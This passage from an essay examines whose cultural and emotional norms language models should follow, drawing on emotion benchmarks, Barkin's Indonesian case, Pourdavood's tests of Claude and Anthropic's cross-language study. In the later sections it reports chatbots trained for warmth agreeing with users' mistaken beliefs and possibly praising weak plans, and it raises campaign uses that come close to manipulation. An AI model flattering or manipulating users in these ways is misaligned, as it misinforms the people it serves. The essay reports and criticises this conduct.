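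Training on the full range of native speakers' answers would reduce the risk of stereotypes. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes a corresponding test, which compares the distribution of a model's answers with that of survey responses. Some of the necessary data already exists for emotion. CEDAR records minority answers for most of its stories, although five annotators per story give only a rough idea of how answers vary across a population.

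## Whose emotional norms a model should follow

A developer who knows how to move a model toward Ethiopian or Japanese norms still has to decide whether to do it, and for which users. People who argue about this often mean different things by "following a norm". A model can predict what members of a group feel, adapt its tone to theirs, or endorse their reaction as right, and it can do any of these without the others.

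### Predicting anger without approving of it

One CuLEmo question is about seeing a woman in "small pants", presumably shorts, on the street. The majority answer in Ethiopia was anger, but GPT-4 predicted "neutral" there, as it did everywhere else.

Suppose a Mexican woman on her way to Ethiopia asks a chatbot whether she can wear shorts in town. If the answer key is right, a good reply warns her that some people may be angry. The accuracy of the warning doesn't depend on what the model's developers think of the anger, and omitting it would leave her less prepared. Whether the model phrases it briskly or gently is a matter of tone. If the model adds that the onlookers would be right to be angry, it endorses their anger, and a survey of Ethiopians' feelings can't establish whether that anger is justified.

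When a model predicts how people will feel, it should follow the norms of those people, who may not share the user's culture. It is harder to decide which norms should guide the model's tone and what it endorses, and many real questions mix these with prediction. Someone who asks "Is it normal to be angry about this?" wants to know how common the anger is, but probably also wants permission to feel it. If the model answers "Yes, most people would be," it is only describing how common the anger is, but the answer will sound like approval.

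Anthropic allows its model Claude to explain a belief or practice without endorsing it. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, gives the example of tarot. Claude can explain what a card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes clear that it is answering within the practice, and the user can still ask what it thinks. By the same reasoning, Claude could explain why a passer-by would be angry at a woman in shorts without sharing the anger. But Askell and colleagues ask for more care where an answer could lead to harm.

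### When a matching tone is unwelcome

*Affective alignment* is a name for a match in tone. He, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, use it for how closely the emotions and moral attitudes in a model's writing resemble what people express in comparable circumstances. They had 36 models write tweets about COVID-19 and abortion, 2,000 for each subtopic, and compared them with millions of tweets by American liberals and conservatives. A separate program scored every tweet for 11 emotions. The alignment of a model with a group on one topic is

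alignment = 1 − JSD(model's emotions, group's emotions)

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose 60% of a group's tweets are angry and 40% are sad. A model that wrote only angry tweets would get a perfect score on a majority-vote benchmark, because it would always match the group's most common emotion. But its alignment would be only 0.51, leaving aside an adjustment that He and colleagues make for related emotions.

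Nearly all the models were further from both political groups than the groups were from each other. On mask mandates, GPT-3.5 and a Llama 2 chat model expressed much more optimism than people did, and much less anger and disgust. Telling a model to write as a liberal or a conservative usually brought it closer to that group, but rarely as close as the two groups were to each other. The models are now old, and the people were all Americans on Twitter, where anger is common. Still, the excess positivity resembles what Bhattacharyya and colleagues found when models role-played white Americans.

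He and colleagues think matching tone helps in mental health support and in teaching, where a program should adjust to a student's emotional state. They consider it undesirable in news reporting, where it could slant the coverage, in court, where too much empathy could bias the presentation of facts, and in diplomacy, where a negotiator has to hold firm. They don't conclude that models should be angrier. A news report about a woman harassed for wearing shorts should describe the crowd's anger without sounding angry at her or at the crowd.

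Their list of good uses also includes election campaigns, where a model could address different groups of voters in ways that resonate with them. This example is doubtful, because a program that takes on each audience's anger to win its votes comes close to manipulation. Askell and colleagues let Claude appeal to emotions only where the appeal is accurate and relevant.

### Advice in perfect Indonesian

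In the April 2026 essay *AI’s Fluency in Other Languages Hides a Western Worldview*, the anthropologist Gareth Barkin argues that models should follow the norms of the user's culture. A friend in Indonesia had asked ChatGPT, in Indonesian, how to handle a difficult family dispute. The reply was grammatically flawless, but it advised him to put his own preferences first, speak directly, and consider cutting off relatives who didn't respect his boundaries. Barkin, who has studied Indonesia for more than 30 years, thinks the advice reflects American assumptions and that consensus and family harmony matter more in Indonesian life.

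Barkin then questioned ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English and Indonesian. Some questions concerned *malu*, which dictionaries translate as "shame" or "embarrassment". Anthropologists describe it as closer to an awareness of one's place among other people. A person may feel *malu* after speaking out of turn in front of elders, or when a relative's behaviour reflects badly on the household. The models mentioned this social side when Barkin asked them to define the word. When a scenario merely used it, all three treated *malu* as a private emotion, and a typical reply recommended self-reflection and building confidence. The models evidently had the local meaning available but didn't use it unprompted. Veselovsky and colleagues found the same for cultural facts.

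Barkin's best argument is that many users might not notice when a chatbot's assumptions differ from their own, though Barkin's friend did. Muslim viewers in the Nigerian city of Kano reinterpret Bollywood films to fit their own values, which they can do because they know the films are foreign. A chatbot, by contrast, gives advice in the user's own language and in an attentive tone, with no sign of where its assumptions come from.

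The essay gives limited evidence for its argument. Barkin doesn't report how many prompts or replies he examined, so readers can't tell how often the models went wrong, and the family dispute is a single conversation. He also relies on the finding by Schut and colleagues that models tend to work through English, which holds for some models much more than for others. "American" may also be the wrong label, since many Americans would hesitate to cut off their family too. The University of Puget Sound, where he teaches, quotes him as calling the voice of AI "elite, secular, and American".

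A more basic objection is that a model that follows Indonesian norms would recommend harmony to everyone in Indonesia, including people whose families mistreat them. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) describes a pluralist view that avoids this problem, on which advice should help users deal with their actual social circumstances without endorsing harmful practices. A reply to Barkin's friend could explain how his relatives would probably take a direct confrontation, suggest a way of raising the matter that lets everyone save face, and mention that he may keep his distance if nothing works. Most of the improvement would come from predicting more accurately what Indonesians feel, which doesn't require the model to put harmony first.

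Words such as *malu* also put two reasonable aims in conflict. In *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI*, Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out that developers may want a model to apply the same concepts in every language and also to use each word as its speakers do. If *malu* differs in meaning from "shame", a model can't treat the two as one concept and still use *malu* as Indonesian speakers do.

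### The person behind the nationality

A user's nationality is a poor guide to what they want, because individuals from different national groups overlap considerably, even when the differences between the groups are well documented. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should involve users throughout the design of a model, because individual users differ in their goals, knowledge, cultural background and needs.

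A little personal information can outweigh a large national majority. Suppose that 70% of people in some country would rather keep the peace with a sister than tell her they are angry. A user from that country writes a sentence that is three times as common among people who want to speak up as among people who want to keep the peace. The odds that she wants to keep the peace are then

70 × 1 : 30 × 3 = 70 : 90

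so the probability has dropped from 70% to 44%. A model that still gave her the national answer would be ignoring the better evidence.

But many messages contain no such sentence. A model must then assume something, and if it doesn't use the national figure, it will use whatever its training made most likely. Remembering earlier conversations would help, as some chatbots already do, but it means storing intimate details about people's families and feelings. Following the individual's norms also works badly if the model agrees with everything the user says.

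A model can sensibly base its first guess about a person's emotional norms on their culture, as long as it readily drops that guess. Models don't seem to do this well yet, since their answers for any one nationality are so uniform.

### Showing the range of reactions

A model could convey several norms instead of picking one. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) distinguishes three ways to do this. As an invented example, suppose that 60% of people in an Ethiopian town would be angry at a woman in shorts, 25% would feel nothing in particular and 15% would be worried for her.

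- *Overton pluralism* means giving the whole range of reasonable answers in one reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable. The model would tell the traveller that many people would be angry, some wouldn't care and a few would worry about her.
- *Steerable pluralism* means taking on a particular perspective faithfully when told to. Asked how a devout grandmother would react, and then how a student would, the model would answer differently, and each answer would be true to such people.
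- *Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as it occurs in the population. Asked the same question 100 times, the model would answer "anger" about 60 times, "neutral" 25 times and "worry" 15 times.

Distributional pluralism suits researchers who use models in place of survey participants. It would be bad for advising the traveller, because one time in four she would hear that nobody minds. She needs the Overton answer, preferably with rough proportions, because without them it would only tell her that some people feel one way and others feel another, which is true of almost any situation.

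The main difficulty is the word "reasonable". Someone has to decide which reactions belong in the range, and people who think anger at bare legs is unreasonable may want to leave it out. That would be a mistake in a prediction, because the traveller will meet the angry people whether or not their anger is reasonable. But if a parent wants advice on how to feel about their own daughter wearing shorts, the developer has to decide which reactions count as reasonable. A survey of viewpoints is also little comfort to someone crying after a quarrel.

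All three methods need data on how reactions vary within a country. Belay and colleagues suggest modelling the individual annotators instead of their majority vote.

### One default for everyone

A developer could also choose a single set of norms, publish it and apply it everywhere. The universalist argument for this, as Pourdavood presents it, is that every user then gets advice based on equality and individual autonomy. Publishing the norms also lets users and critics see what the developer intended and object to it.

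Anthropic comes close to this position, since one constitution covers all its general-access Claude models. But Askell and colleagues don't claim to have found a fixed set of correct values. They tell Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, partly because it talks to so many people that it could make their opinions more alike. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the blogger thezvi quotes their hope that people from many ethical traditions would see Claude as "culturally savvy".

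Pourdavood tested how far Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, adapts to a user's country. He turned 55 questions from the World Values Survey into requests for advice. In one, a father from a traditional family has just learned that his 19-year-old son is gay. The father is torn between his parents, who want him to condemn it, and his wife, who wants to support the son. Claude answered each request once with no country mentioned and once for each of 12 countries, named in an opening such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt". Another copy of Claude then rated the position each reply implied on the survey's scale. A human rater who checked 40 of the replies agreed closely with Claude's ratings.

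The country made almost no difference to the ratings. They shifted by about a tenth of a standard deviation on average, and in three quarters of the comparisons they didn't change at all. When a rating did change, it moved toward the country's actual average 60% of the time. Only 3.5% of the replies left the matter to the user's own values or culture. On questions about gender and family, none did, and 80% gave a clear recommendation.

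These ratings measure what Claude recommended. A reply that described in detail how an Egyptian grandfather would react could get the same rating as one that never mentioned him, so the study doesn't show that Claude misjudges what people in Egypt feel. The study also concerns values rather than emotions, and the model is older than the January 2026 constitution.

Pourdavood claims that Claude's values lie beyond those of every human population. In a separate test, Claude answered the survey questions directly, and on 31 of 47 items its answer fell outside the range of all 90 countries' averages. But an average almost never reaches the end of a scale, while a single respondent often does. One of the 31 items asks whether people would object to having drug addicts as neighbours, with two possible answers scored 1 and 2. Claude gave the tolerant answer, a 2. The most tolerant country averaged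 1.64, which means that 64% of people there gave the same answer as Claude, even though that answer lies outside the range of country averages. Claude is unusual in taking the most liberal position on so many questions at once.

The comparison with countries is more useful for judging Barkin's label. Claude's answers were most similar to those from Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand, and the United States ranked 14th. If there is a default here, it is more northern European than American.

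Critics object to a single default because a few people from one tradition wrote it. In an earlier experiment, about 1,000 members of the public helped write a constitution for Claude, but all of them were Americans. Pourdavood calls for authors from around the world. That would make the process fairer, but it wouldn't settle the dispute. National averages on whether homosexuality is justifiable range from 1.12 to 9.02 on a ten-point scale, so a compromise in the middle would satisfy hardly anyone.

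### Claude is warmer in Arabic and Hindi

Claude's tone changes with the language. Anthropic sampled 309,815 conversations for *Claude’s values across models and languages*, the study behind the news reports of July 2026. In each conversation, a user had given Claude a subjective task, such as commenting on a plan. The sample covered three models and the 20 languages that people use most with Claude, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination of model and language.

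Claude labelled which of 339 values, such as encouragement or accuracy, appeared in each conversation. A statistical method then reduced these values to four scales, based on which ones tend to occur together. One scale runs from warmth to rigour. Replies with more of one usually had less of the other, though a reply can be both warm and rigorous. Anthropic controlled for the task, the topic and the values that users expressed, so that the results wouldn't just reflect what speakers of each language talk about.

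Claude's responses differed most between languages on the scale from warmth to rigour. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic, where it was more polite and playful and more often affirmed people's ideas. It was most rigorous in English and Russian, where it more often challenged assumptions and asked for evidence. It was also most deferential in Arabic and most cautious about risks in English. Anthropic notes that two people who ask about the same business plan, one in Hindi and one in Russian, could get different impressions of how good it is.

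Anthropic compared Claude only with itself, but the subheading of Tran's news article *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (2026) misreports the finding as Claude in Arabic showing more warmth than other language models. The Decoder points out that the four scales behind the finding cover only about 15% of the remaining variation in values, and that Anthropic couldn't fully rule out language bias in the labels, which a Claude model assigned. If Arabic uses more courtesies than English in ordinary conversation, the labelling model may have counted some of them as warmth.

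Nobody seems to have chosen these differences. Anthropic writes that the constitution doesn't specify how Claude's values should vary across languages. It also writes that it doesn't know which properties of the training data cause the variation and isn't sure how much of the variation is desirable. Different conversational norms could justify some of it. For example, an Arabic speaker may find the English style cold, and a Russian speaker may find the Hindi style insincere.

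But training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate. *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026) reports that extra training for warmth lowered chatbots' accuracy by up to 30% and made them 40% more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief. The experiment tested models trained for warmth, so it doesn't show that Claude makes more mistakes in Arabic, but it does give Anthropic a good reason to check. Local manners can shape a model's tone, such as how politely it greets someone, but they are a poor excuse for praising a weak business plan, because that misinforms the person who wrote it.

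Claude leaned further toward polished, confident answers, and away from admitting uncertainty, in Indonesian than in any of the other 19 languages. Barkin's friend was using ChatGPT, but if other models behave similarly, the tone of their advice would add to Barkin's worry by making a cultural mismatch even harder to notice.

### Asking first

A model that doesn't know what a user wants can ask instead of guessing from the user's language or country. Askell and colleagues recommend something similar for a person with a difficult medical diagnosis, who may not want to hear how likely a treatment is to work. They write that Claude may need to find out gently what the person wants to know.

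Asking the user also has drawbacks. An upset person may not want to answer a list of questions, and "What is your cultural background?" sounds bureaucratic. The answer also doesn't help much, because the model still has only a national average to go on. "Do you want to patch things up with your brother, or do you need some distance from him?" is easier to answer and much more informative.

Models also need to recognise when to ask users what they want. A thought experiment in the constitution can help, though Askell and colleagues use it mostly for requests that could be dangerous. Claude should imagine 1,000 different people sending the same message and choose the best reply to all of them. If 1,000 Indonesians wrote about a family dispute, most might want to restore harmony, while some would be looking for a way out. The model should ask which the user wants if advice that helps one group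 would hurt the other, but it does not need to ask if one reply can serve both. The method fails if the model misjudges who would send the message, as it would if it assumed that everyone in Indonesia was devoted to harmony and so never asked.

### Disputed norms, migrants and dissenters

The majority answer in Ethiopia to the question about shorts may hide considerable disagreement. Three votes out of five were enough to make "anger" the correct answer. If the five annotators were a random sample, a vote of three to two would be compatible with anything from about 15% to 95% of Ethiopians being angry. Even a unanimous vote would only suggest that the share is at least about 48%. Belay and colleagues suggest that researchers look at how age, gender, education, politics and religion affect such answers, and any of these could matter here. The woman in shorts may also be Ethiopian, and a model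 that treats anger as the Ethiopian norm favors the people who disapprove of her.

When a user is a migrant, one conversation can involve several sets of norms. A woman in Rotterdam might write to Claude in Indonesian about a quarrel with her mother in Jakarta. Her mother may be hurt by a directness that the daughter's Dutch colleagues would hardly notice, and the daughter's own feelings may have changed since she emigrated, as De Leersnyder and colleagues describe among Turkish immigrants in Belgium. Claude sensibly replies by default in the language the user writes in, but the language doesn't show whether the daughter wants to act as people do in Jakarta or in Rotterdam. The model should predict the mother's and daughter's feelings separately, and let the daughter decide how much weight to give each.

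Some people turn to a chatbot because they don't share the norms around them. If the gay son in Pourdavood's scenario wrote from a country where most people condemn homosexuality, a model that followed local norms would repeat what he already hears at home. This is the strongest argument against making the user's culture the standard for what a model endorses. The son needs a model that doesn't condemn him but can accurately predict how angry his relatives are likely to be. Pourdavood notes that laws and the consequences of following advice differ between countries, so encouragement to tell the family could be harmless in Sweden and dangerous elsewhere.

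The opposite mistake is to assume that every unhappy relative needs to escape. Barkin's friend had asked only how to handle a dispute, but he got advice to consider cutting people off.

### Emotional support

Misreading a feeling does the most damage when someone is asking for comfort. A person who feels *malu* because of a brother's behaviour may be wondering how to restore the family's standing. If a chatbot treats this as low self-confidence and encourages the person to stop caring what others think, following that advice could hurt the relationships the feeling is about. Belay and colleagues warn that models trained or tested on their data could end up being used in mental health or social support, and they advise against using them in high-stakes settings without safeguards and testing with users.

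In the constitution, Askell and colleagues use the example of a user whose pet has died of a preventable illness and who asks whether they could have done something differently. They suggest that Claude could point out that things look clearer in hindsight and that the grief reflects how much the person cared, instead of simply saying that nothing could have been done. This reply is honest and kind, but it assumes that the user will find comfort in having the feeling affirmed. Someone who feels guilty toward the family members who shared the pet may care more about how to make amends.

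Askell and colleagues also reject a rule that Claude should always recommend professional help when emotions come up, since it could teach the model to protect itself instead of caring about the person. Users who only want to vent can switch such suggestions off if there are no signs of risk. But a model that has learned to recognise despair mainly from people who express it openly may miss those signs in someone who is more restrained. When a model is unsure of its interpretation, offering it as a guess is safer than basing advice on it. For example, it could say, "It sounds as if you're worried about what this means for your parents. Is that right?"

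Direct evidence of what users in different countries want from such support is scarce. Anthropic interviewed 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages, but according to Gülen (2026), in *Anthropic releases the world’s largest study on global AI attitudes*, the interviews were about how people feel about AI. The main results in that account concern success at work and more free time. In its July study, Anthropic says that it doesn't know what kinds of variation users in different languages want. The volunteers in Havaldar and colleagues' study and the Hausa speakers in Ahmad and colleagues' study rated answers by whether a native speaker would give them. A reply can match how most Hausa speakers would feel and still not help one who feels differently.

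A more useful study would ask people in several countries to describe a recent upset, then rate replies that differ in one respect at a time. Some replies would name the feeling most common in that country, and others the feeling the person had reported. Some would recommend what most people there approve of, while others would set out several options. Comparing the ratings would show whether users care more about being understood as individuals or about getting advice that fits local norms. The researchers would also need to contact the participants again some weeks later, because people may like a warm reply on the day and later regret following it.
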